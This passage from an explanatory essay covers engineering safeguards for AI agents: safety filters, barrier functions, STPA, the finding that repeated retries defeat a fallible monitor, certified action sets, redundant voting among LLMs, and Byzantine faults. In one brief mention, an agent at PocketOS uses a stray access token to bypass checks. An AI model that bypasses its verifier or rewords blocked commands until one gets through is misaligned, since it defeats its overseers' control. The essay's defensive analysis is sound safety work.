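The untrusted component may also be a person. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine and must stay safe however often they press the button. Another case is a fighter pilot, who may faint in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up or focus too hard on a target. A test engineer quoted by DefenceTalk counted 34 cases of US Air Force F-16s flying into the ground while under control between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

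Since 2014, many F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, software predicts the aircraft's path from its position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. This manoeuvre is much simpler than combat flying. The system waits until the last instant because taking over during ordinary low flying would itself be dangerous. Air Combat Command has a design rule that the system should activate only when required to prevent a collision.

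Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. One pilot, a student, lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and came round as the aircraft was righting itself. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count and says that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, which cause three quarters of F-16 deaths.

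Such counts involve judgement, because nobody knows whether a disoriented pilot would have recovered unaided. According to EurAsian Times, the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts one. A list of saves also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, air forces evidently find the record convincing. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, and Israel is buying it for its F-16s, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

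The protection holds only if the map and the navigation are accurate and the aircraft can still perform the manoeuvre. Pilots can override it, which makes sense because they may see that the map is wrong. Giving an agent a similar override would void the guarantee, because the agent is the component the designers don't trust.

### Safe sets and safety filters

Control engineers have a precise definition of the states from which a rescue is still possible. They choose a margin ℓ(*s*), a number that is negative if state *s* is a failure and otherwise measures the distance to failure. The safety value function is then

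*V*(*s*) = max over all courses of action of (min over all future times *t* of ℓ(*s*ₜ)).

*V* is the smallest margin the system will reach if it does everything possible from now on to avoid failure. The safe set consists of the states where *V* is zero or more. From any state outside it, the system will eventually fail, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

For example, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025, published in conference proceedings in 2026), Pandya, Bland and colleagues tested an assistant that had to get a shopping cart below a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart holds $110 of goods and the five most expensive items total $65. Removing them leaves $45, so *V* is $5 if only the margin at checkout counts.

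Suppose the assistant first removes a $2 item. It has four removals left, and the four most expensive items together cost $56, so the lowest total it can reach is $52. The total has fallen from $110 to $108, but *V* has dropped to −$2 and the cart has left the safe set. A check based only on the total would have counted this as an improvement.

The function satisfies a recursion. If action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, the action's score is

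*Q*(*s*, *a*) = min(ℓ(*s*′), *V*(*s*′)),

and *V*(*s*) is the score of the best available action. This yields all three parts of a safety filter, a program that stands between a controller and the plant. The monitor computes *Q* for the proposed action. The fallback is the action with the highest *Q*. The switching rule passes the proposal on if its score is not negative and otherwise substitutes the fallback. Such a filter interferes as little as possible, since it steps in only when a proposal would make failure unavoidable.

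Computing *V* exactly takes a search through all courses of action, which is feasible only for small systems. A control barrier function is a cheaper substitute. The engineer looks for a function *h* that is negative in every failure state, and the filter admits an action only if

*h*(*s*ₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)·*h*(*s*ₜ), for a fixed γ above 0 and at most 1.

The margin *h* may shrink by at most a fraction γ in each step, so if it starts at zero or above, it never falls below zero. In continuous time, the condition is d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α·*h* for a positive constant α. When a command violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it.

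Suppose the bicycle shop's database server has 50 gigabytes of disk space free beyond its reserve, and γ is 0.2 per hour. The agent's jobs and everything else together may then write 10 gigabytes in the first hour, 8 in the second and 6.4 in the third, and under this limit they never reach the reserve. But the guarantee also requires that some permitted action exist in every state where *h* is zero or above. If customers' orders add 1 gigabyte an hour whatever the agent does, and the agent can't free up space, no action can keep writes within the limit once the margin falls below 5 gigabytes. *h* is then not a valid barrier function, and the guarantee does not hold.

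### Where the constraints come from

Engineers have to decide what counts as failure before they can compute a margin. Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this purpose. It treats an accident as a loss of control, which can occur even when no part is broken. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each control action, they then ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, take it, take it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They write a constraint to rule out each danger they find. Finally, they look for causes, such as a controller using outdated information about the plant.

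At the bicycle shop, the command "delete the old database" is dangerous if the new database is incomplete, so the constraint is that nobody may delete the old one until an independent check has found every order in the new one. It is just as useful to ask when omitting a command would be dangerous. If the agent closes the shop for maintenance and then gets stuck, the danger is that it never sends the command to reopen.

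In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument about a language-model agent inside an AI company. Mylius listed unsafe control actions, traced how some of them could arise, and concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured analysis may miss. This was an exercise on paper, so it doesn't show that the resulting constraints prevent accidents.

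### A learned filter for language-model agents

Nobody can write down *V* for every text an agent might receive, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, with a billion parameters, to estimate it. In training, the model steered a simulated vehicle past obstacles using a written description of the scene, and the margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The trained model served as both monitor and fallback.

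When the fallback steered the whole way, 77.3 percent of runs reached the goal safely and 18.8 percent ended in failure. A comparison filter that received the exact state of the simulation instead of text succeeded in 85.2 percent of runs and failed in 13.2 percent. The best general-purpose model without this training, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in only 39.5 percent, but a result from a 2025 model on its lowest reasoning setting is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

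The monitor was weaker than the fallback. It correctly classified 99 percent of the actions from which the fallback would recover, but only 56 percent of those from which it would not, so it would have allowed the other 44 percent. Those cases violate Sha's condition that the fallback must work from the states where it takes over. A learned estimate of the safe set may be useful, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof does.

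Pandya and colleagues also tested the filter with three other language models driving the vehicle. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, retrained for this task. The classifier can only flag an action as unsafe, after which the run stops. It had the lowest failure rate, but the vehicle reached its goal no more often than with no filter, because a run that would have crashed instead ended in the middle of the road, and neither counts as a success. The simulation also favored the classifier by letting a run end at once, which a car at speed can't do.

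Adding a good fallback to the classifier barely helped. The classifier had learned to predict whether the next action would cause a collision, and by the time it predicts one, the vehicle may already have left the safe set. The monitor has to warn early enough for the fallback to steer away, so Pandya and colleagues trained the monitor and the fallback together.

In another test, the filter could only advise a simulated driver. The experimenters gave it the correct manoeuvre, so it only had to word the advice persuasively. Its warnings raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent.

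The shopping test had only eight starting carts. The trained filter met the budget with seven of them, and the same small model without the training met it with five. GPT-4o also met it with seven, without any special training, so the test is weak evidence for the method. GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable general model may already find the fallback in familiar situations.

The method is hard to apply more widely mainly because it needs a simulator that reliably predicts which actions end badly. Researchers can build one for driving and shopping carts, but a simulator for the bicycle shop's agent would have to predict how arbitrary commands would affect servers, customers and suppliers. The filter also has one fixed definition of failure, so an owner with a different budget rule might have to retrain it.

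### Repeated tries against a fallible check

An agent whose command a filter rejects will usually try another one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that this can defeat a check that looks reliable. Suppose that a check wrongly admits 5 percent of unsafe proposals, and that an agent submits one unsafe proposal after another until the check admits one. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is

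1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. The agent doesn't need any hostile intent for this, only variety and persistence.

The result depends heavily on how much the check's errors overlap across attempts. If the check accepts or rejects all variants of a command together, the probability stays at 0.05 however often the agent tries. If its errors never coincide, the probability reaches 0.5 after 10 tries and certainty after 20. An agent that rewords a blocked command could fall anywhere in this range, so a 5 percent error rate on single proposals doesn't limit the risk from an agent that may retry.

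Wan and colleagues propose certifying the whole set of admissible actions instead of one proposal at a time. Before it looks at any proposal, the verifier computes this set and a bound on the probability that it contains any unsafe action. A proposed action outside the set triggers the fallback. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst possible source of proposals, even if it knows the true state and the set, can get an unsafe action executed with exactly the probability that the set contains one. A 5 percent bound therefore still holds after 50 tries. The owner can also replace the agent's model without a new safety argument.

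The bound applies to a single decision, and the risks of successive decisions add up. A bound of 0.05 percent per decision allows a risk of up to 10 percent over 200 decisions, plus any risk that remains in the fallback. Wan and colleagues therefore advise engineers to make the admission rule deterministic, so that only the state of the plant is statistically uncertain.

Nobody can list every safe shell command, but the shop's owner could define a catalogue of permitted actions. The agent might be allowed to read any log, restart any of three services and add up to two servers. *Stable Agentic Control* restricted its agents in a similar way. The drawback of a catalogue is that the agent can't take any useful action the owner forgot to include.

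The theorem also assumes no bypass, meaning that the agent can act on the plant only through the verifier. The stray access token that the agent at PocketOS used was a bypass. A rule that waives the check whenever an agent reports high confidence would be another, since the agent could always report it. The proof covers only one gate, but the shop's agent has a shell, a deployment tool and a mailbox. Wan and colleagues note that several gates on separate channels would require a new calculation.

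### When two states look the same

Even a perfect rule is of limited use if the verifier can't tell which state the plant is in. Suppose that a certain action is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let β be the probability that the verifier withholds the action in the first state, and ᾱ the probability that it certifies an unsafe set in the second. Let δ measure how different the two states look, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for perfectly distinguishable. Wan and colleagues prove that

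ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

Suppose the shop's dashboard shows "copy complete" both when the new database has every order and when the last hour of orders is missing. Deleting the old database is harmless in the first case and disastrous in the second. If the dashboard is the verifier's only evidence, δ is 0, and a verifier that permits the deletion 95 percent of the time when it is harmless will also permit it at least 95 percent of the time when it is disastrous.

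A cleverer rule can't solve this problem, but counting the orders in both databases would provide better evidence and raise δ. The engineers could also design the system so that the bad state can't occur, or the agent could choose an action that is acceptable in both states, such as keeping the old database for another week. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over.

### The case for three layers of checks

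Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, however well engineers build it. Their reason is that different facts become available at different times. They rely on three premises:

- Whether a plan matches the user's intentions and the rules has to be settled before the agent acts, because actions may be irreversible.
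- Whether the surroundings permit the plan depends on the state of the world, which only observation at the time of execution can reveal.
- Whether the execution itself is safe depends on a sequence of states that doesn't exist until the system is running.

Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot that has to visit three residents. The first layer rejects a plan that would disturb residents during rest hours, the second blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and the third stops the robot when someone steps into the corridor. Each layer after the first is designed on the assumption that the previous layer's guarantee holds. They conclude that any design with fewer than three layers either leaves one kind of safety unchecked or implicitly contains all three.

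That conclusion is less striking than it sounds because of its second half, which counts a single program that checks the plan, then the surroundings and then the movement as three hidden layers. The argument is therefore about when checks happen rather than how many components perform them. Separate layers do have the advantage that auditors can examine each one and estimate its error rate.

The first premise fits a care robot better than the shop's agent. Bensalem and colleagues want the plan approved before the system observes the world, but an agent told that the shop is slow has no plan until it has looked at the servers. It keeps revising its plan as it reads, so the check against the owner's wishes has to be repeated throughout the task. Its actions also differ in how reversible they are, since it can undo a restart more easily than a deletion.

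The second and third stages may also merge for software. A tool call that renames a file has essentially no trajectory, so one check immediately before it may be enough. Other actions need more than that, because a restart that looks harmless can set off a retry storm that gets worse over the following minutes.

Bensalem and colleagues also calculate the probability that all three layers work at once if they individually work 95, 90 and 92 percent of the time. Without further assumptions, this probability is at least 0.77. They give two exact formulas for it, but their illustrative inputs yield 0.826 from one and 0.857 from the other, so those inputs are inconsistent. The numbers are therefore not evidence of how much three layers would help. The observation about timing still holds despite these objections. A check can't certify something that depends on facts nobody has yet observed, so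 approving the agent's plan in the morning doesn't establish that the command it issues at noon is safe.

### Stopping halfway through a database migration

For some machines, stopping is a good fallback. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes laboratory cars that kept colliding because a camera system misjudged their positions. Crenshaw's Simplex design stopped a car whenever its location was uncertain. An aircraft in flight can't safely stop, and a software agent may be able to do so at some moments but not at others.

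Suppose that the bicycle shop's agent is moving the order database to a new machine. It copies the old orders, directs new orders to the new machine, copies the ones that arrived in the meantime, and finally deletes the old database. A reasonable definition of failure is that the shop loses an order it has accepted, or that customers can't order for more than an hour. What an emergency stop would do depends on when it comes:

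| The agent stops | What it leaves behind | What still avoids failure |
|---|---|---|
| while copying the old orders | a complete old database and a partial new one | carry on with the old database |
| after directing new orders to the new machine | two databases, neither of them complete | pause ordering, copy the missing orders and reopen within the hour |
| after copying everything, before the deletion | a complete new database and an older one for reference | carry on with the new database |
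| after the deletion | only the new database | carry on, if the copy has no hidden flaw |

In the second row, the safe course is a short procedure that somebody must write and test before the migration begins. Just ending the agent's program would leave the shop taking orders while part of its records were missing, and switching back to the old database would lose the newest ones. The procedure must be able to run without the agent, and the agent must not be able to edit it, which is Sha's condition of protection. An agent with full administrator rights on the same servers would violate that condition.

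Even the state in the first row is safe only for a limited time. Many databases keep a log of every change until the new machine has read it. If stopping the agent also stops the copying, the log keeps growing. With 60 gigabytes free and 5 gigabytes of changes an hour, the disk fills up after 12 hours unless someone intervenes, and the old database stops accepting orders. Stopping the agent also doesn't cancel jobs it has already scheduled, so a deletion scheduled for that night will still run.

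The owner can enlarge the safe set by changing the plan. If the system writes every new order to both databases until an independent check has passed, the shop can return to the old database at any time before its deletion. Only the deletion is then irreversible, and the owner can reserve that step for a person.

AI companies have begun to address whether models will stop when told to. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, though Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. An agent that accepts shutdown in the middle of the migration complies with the code but leaves the shop with two incomplete databases.

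## Voting among redundant copies

One way to guard against an unreliable component is to run several copies of it and act on the answer that most of them give. In 1956 John von Neumann asked, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, how a machine could compute correctly if each of its elementary parts sometimes produced the wrong output. According to *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018), his answer was that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. This requires the parts to err rarely enough and independently of one another.

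### Two out of three

Let *p* be the probability that a copy gives a wrong answer. A vote among three copies fails if exactly two are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three are wrong, which has probability *p*³. The total is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, so voting makes failures 34 times rarer. If *p* is above one half, voting makes failures more likely, because the majority is usually wrong. The calculation also assumes that the program counting the votes works.

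Now suppose that a fifth of each copy's failures come from a cause that affects all three copies at once, such as a power cut. With probability 0.002 the shared cause occurs and the vote fails. Otherwise each copy fails independently with probability 0.008, which keeps its overall failure rate at 0.01. The vote then fails with probability

0.002 + 0.998·(3·0.008² − 2·0.008³) ≈ 0.0022.

The gain has fallen from 34-fold to less than 5-fold. Adding copies barely helps, because even a thousand copies would all fail together with probability 0.002.

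When a single cause makes several redundant copies fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### N-version programming

Running three copies of the same program doesn't protect against a bug in it, because all three copies contain the bug. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams independently write their own versions of a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions on the same input and acts on the majority output.

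Engineers also built systems with only two versions of a program. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways near Gothenburg also used two programs to control signals, which turned red when the programs disagreed. Two versions can't produce a majority when they disagree, but their disagreement can reveal an error, which is enough if the system has a safe state to go to.

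Some supporters hoped that voting would make careful testing unnecessary. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. The approach depended on separately written programs failing independently, which Avižienis called its "fundamental conjecture".

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986 Knight and Leveson published the first experiment designed to test the conjecture statistically. Students at the University of Virginia wrote 9 programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

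The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment, and each got a different set so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases. For each case, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

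Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was wrong in just under 1 percent of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. Drawing programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If those failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

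About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. When testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer considered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

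### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and several of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed in 0.07 percent of cases on average, while those in an earlier UCLA experiment failed in 27 percent, though the UCLA test cases may have been deliberately hard. They also argued that counting identical faults is not enough, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the later UCLA study had tested independence.

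Their reply is one side's account of a bitter argument. Still, a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Its programmers used a method close to that of the later UCLA study, and one of the critics was on the team, so a careless process at two universities is not a good explanation for the lack of independence.

Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most programs were wrong, even if the wrong programs all gave different answers. In that case no wrong answer has a majority, and the system could report a problem instead. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no output has failed too. Which position makes sense depends on whether the plant can wait without a command, as a train can at a red signal but an aircraft cannot.

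Voting still reduced failures, from an average of about 700 per million cases for a single program to about 40 for a vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have given about 1 per million for the vote. Knight and Leveson concluded that predictions based on independence may be far too optimistic, but they did not conclude that N-version programming was useless.

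Testing can't validate such predictions when the required reliability is extremely high because, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, experiments can't confirm that the versions fail independently. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, nobody can run it long enough to see whether its versions fail together more often than independent versions would.

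### Why some inputs defeat several programs at once

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write from a specification, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. If the versions are a random sample of these programs, they fail independently on any given input, each with probability θ(*x*). Over all inputs, a single version fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ. Two versions fail together with probability

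E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value if the versions failed independently, and the second is the variance in difficulty between inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the next version is more likely to fail too.

In the following examples a single version always fails on 1 percent of inputs, and only the spread of difficulty changes:

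| Difficulty of the inputs | Failure rate of one version | Failure rate of a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 for every input | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| θ = 0.1 for one input in 10, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.0028 |
| θ = 0.5 for one input in 50, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| θ = 0.8 for one input in 80, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.0112 |

Voting makes no difference in the third row and does slight harm in the last. A questionnaire from the Virginia and Irvine experiment gave this explanation some support, because it showed that the programmers had found much the same parts of the problem difficult. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the theory to teams that must use different methods. Requiring different methods can reduce joint failures if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another.

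### The same experiment with coding agents

According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cost used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming. Language models have since made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, 27 of these programs never failed, but two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

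Many of the programs failed on exactly the same inputs, although different agents had written them in different languages. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The circle through all three is much larger when the points lie almost on a line.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one program failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all the failures, so much of the gain comes from outvoting that program. The worst groups still failed 419 times because their members shared a mistake.

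### How often language models share a mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

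Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One possible reason is that strong models are wrong mainly on hard questions, where one wrong option is particularly plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, though some are closer to the truth and better models may choose those more often. Whatever the reason for the overlap, voting fails when the models share the same error.

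*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which model is right.

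If every model is wrong, no vote can produce the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often this happens with 67 models, including leading models of mid-2026. All of them were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), while a statistical model fitted to the errors of each pair predicted 2.3 percent. The overlap in errors between pairs therefore understates the risk that all models fail together. The estimate is based on few problems, and any mistake in the automatic grading would also look like a shared error. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers.

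Choosing models that fail differently helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority vote was wrong less often on all ten benchmarks. The difference was about 1 question in 100 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and largest on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, at 4 in 100. On that exam, however, the diverse groups also left 5 or 6 more questions unanswered and got slightly fewer right.

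The same problem affects a common arrangement in which one model checks another's work. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. They both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two checkers each wrongly accept 5 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 0.25 percent of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 1.7 percent do.

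Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this formula to 15 open models, using the models' internal signals to infer which claims they accept. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When the signals were read another way, that share rose slightly. The checker's accuracy also mattered, since a less accurate checker can cancel the benefit of using a different family. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

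Some shared errors are detectable without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", both are wrong about one of the claims. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and a consistency check cannot distinguish them from correct answers.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for voting, on a task split into tiny steps. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that errs on 1 percent of moves will usually go wrong within the first few hundred.

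The system makes a fresh request to the model for each move. The request contains the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and the model has to return the next move and the resulting positions. The system repeats the request until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. If a single answer is wrong with probability *p*, and all wrong answers are the same, the vote picks the wrong one with probability

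1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.01 and a required lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong decision at each step is about one in 970,000, so the whole task would contain about one mistake on average. A lead of four reduces the chance of any mistake in the task to about 1 percent. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision 99 times less likely, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

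Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was wrong roughly once in 1,000 normal answers, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. The system completed the puzzle without an error. It also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning and made it more likely that two answers to the same step were both wrong.

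All the votes came from the same model, yet the errors were close to independent. In two separate runs on 10,000 random steps, no step was wrong both times. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the probability of error, θ, was small and nearly equal for almost every step. The errors were occasional slips in a task the model could do, so they were unlikely to recur on the next try. Errors about Colombian law, by contrast, recur from one model to the next.

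Even here the steps weren't all alike, and one needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. If the model had been wrong more than half the time on one step in the million, voting would probably have chosen the wrong move and ruined the solution. Meyerson and colleagues also made the task easier by supplying the strategy. They describe their result as a test of execution and leave finding the right plan to future work. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, so the result's interest depends on whether other work can be split up in the same way.

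### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, apply the method to business tasks such as checking invoices and routing customer complaints. The system, from the company Lyzr, divides a job into small actions and gives each one to five inexpensive models. If no answer gets enough support, the system asks for more votes, up to 13. The paper reports that five votes lower the error rate per action from 5 percent to 0.11 percent, and that the extra votes cut it to 3.4 errors per million.

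The first figure is close to what the binomial formula gives for five independent votes. But Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. They model correlation by assuming that with probability ρ all copies succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they err independently. If *P* is the failure rate of an independent vote, the overall failure rate is

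ρ·*p* + (1 − ρ)·*P*.

With ρ = 0.08 and *p* = 0.05, the first term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. Reaching 3.4 per million with 13 votes would require ρ below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues state that the method can tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but this doesn't follow from their equation. Confirming the claimed rate directly would also take many trials, since at 3.4 per million a tester would expect only one error in about 300,000 actions.

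The system collects extra votes only when the models disagree, so a mistake that all of them share doesn't trigger any. Patel and colleagues found that voting failed on ambiguous tasks and on those requiring specialised knowledge that none of the models had. Their design also assumes that faulty copies don't actively work against the vote. A system that must tolerate *f* Byzantine faults, in which copies may do so, needs at least 3*f* + 1 copies.

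### When every copy misreads the instruction

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop tells the maintenance agent to "clear out the old orders" because they are slowing the shop down. The owner wants them moved to an archive, since the accountant still needs them, but most people who use this phrase about a database mean deletion. If 80 percent of copies would delete the orders, a single agent deletes them with probability 0.80, a majority vote of three copies with probability 0.90, and a majority vote of 13 with probability above 0.99.

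Using models from different companies may not help, because they learned the meaning of the phrase from much the same text. Splitting the job into steps doesn't help either, because every copy could list the right orders, write a correct deletion command and confirm that it worked, and the accountant's records would still be gone. The copies lack a fact that only the owner can supply, so asking the owner is more useful than adding votes.

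Voting is more useful against slips, such as a mistyped date or the name of the wrong server. The copies would have to vote on a proposed command before it runs, since three agents that each carry out a deletion provide no protection. The system also needs a way to tell whether two proposals are the same. Exact matching worked for moves in a puzzle, but agents often write the same command in different ways. Patel and colleagues group answers with similar meanings. This is reasonable for "$5M" and "5 million", but it could group a command to delete orders from before 2016 with one to delete orders from before 2026. For the shop, it would be safer to compare the exact server, table and dates in each proposal, and to ask the owner whenever they differ.

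## Agreement when some components misbehave

A majority vote works only if the healthy copies start from the same input. If a broken sensor sends them different readings, they can all compute correctly and still disagree. Builders of distributed systems therefore had to work out how components can agree on one value while some of them misbehave. The difficulty depends on what the faulty components might do.

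### Crashes, omissions and Byzantine faults

The mildest fault is fail-stop. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* defines a fail-stop processor as one that halts before a wrong result becomes visible to other processors, which can detect that it has halted. A component with an omission fault fails to send or receive some messages, but the messages it does send are correct. A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different peers and coordinating with other faulty components.

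Suppose the shop keeps its stock figures on several machines. If machines can fail only by stopping, any answer that arrives is correct, so *t* + 1 machines can survive *t* failures. If a machine may also answer wrongly, a customer's browser that receives "4 saddles" from one machine and "40" from another can't tell which is right. The shop then needs 2*t* + 1 machines to keep correct answers in the majority. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) derives both numbers, assuming that every machine is deterministic and processes the same requests in the same order. Agents usually aren't deterministic. Two healthy agents may answer the same request differently, so a different answer doesn't prove a fault.

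Silence is harder to interpret than a detectable stop, because a silent peer may be dead or just slow. A time limit can distinguish the two only if messages have a known maximum delay and the clocks roughly agree. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) states that agreement is impossible without synchronised clocks or something equivalent, even if faulty components only fail to send messages.

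An agent that has misunderstood its situation often keeps sending fluent, plausible messages. The Byzantine model is therefore the safest assumption for agents, even when nobody is attacking them.

### A faulty clock on an aircraft

In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with much less natural stability, so a computer failure could make one crash. In 1973 it asked the research institute SRI to build an experimental computer for an aircraft's safety-critical functions, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. The design, SIFT, ran each critical task on several processors and voted on the results.

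The processors' clocks had to stay within about 50 microseconds of one another. The traditional method used three clocks, each of which regularly read all three and set itself to the middle value. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues showed in *SIFT* (1978) how a single faulty clock can defeat this method. Suppose clock A shows 2 seconds past noon and clock B shows noon exactly, while the faulty clock C gives A a reading of 3 seconds past noon and B a reading of 1 second before. In seconds past noon, A reads 0, 2 and 3, and B reads −1, 0 and 2. Each finds its own value in the middle, so neither adjusts, and the two good clocks drift apart until the system fails.

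A badly degraded pulse that two detectors register at slightly different moments could have the same effect without any malice. Wensley and colleagues could not estimate how likely that was, so they did not rule it out. They report that no method can work with three clocks if the faulty one may behave arbitrarily, and they describe a method that works with four.

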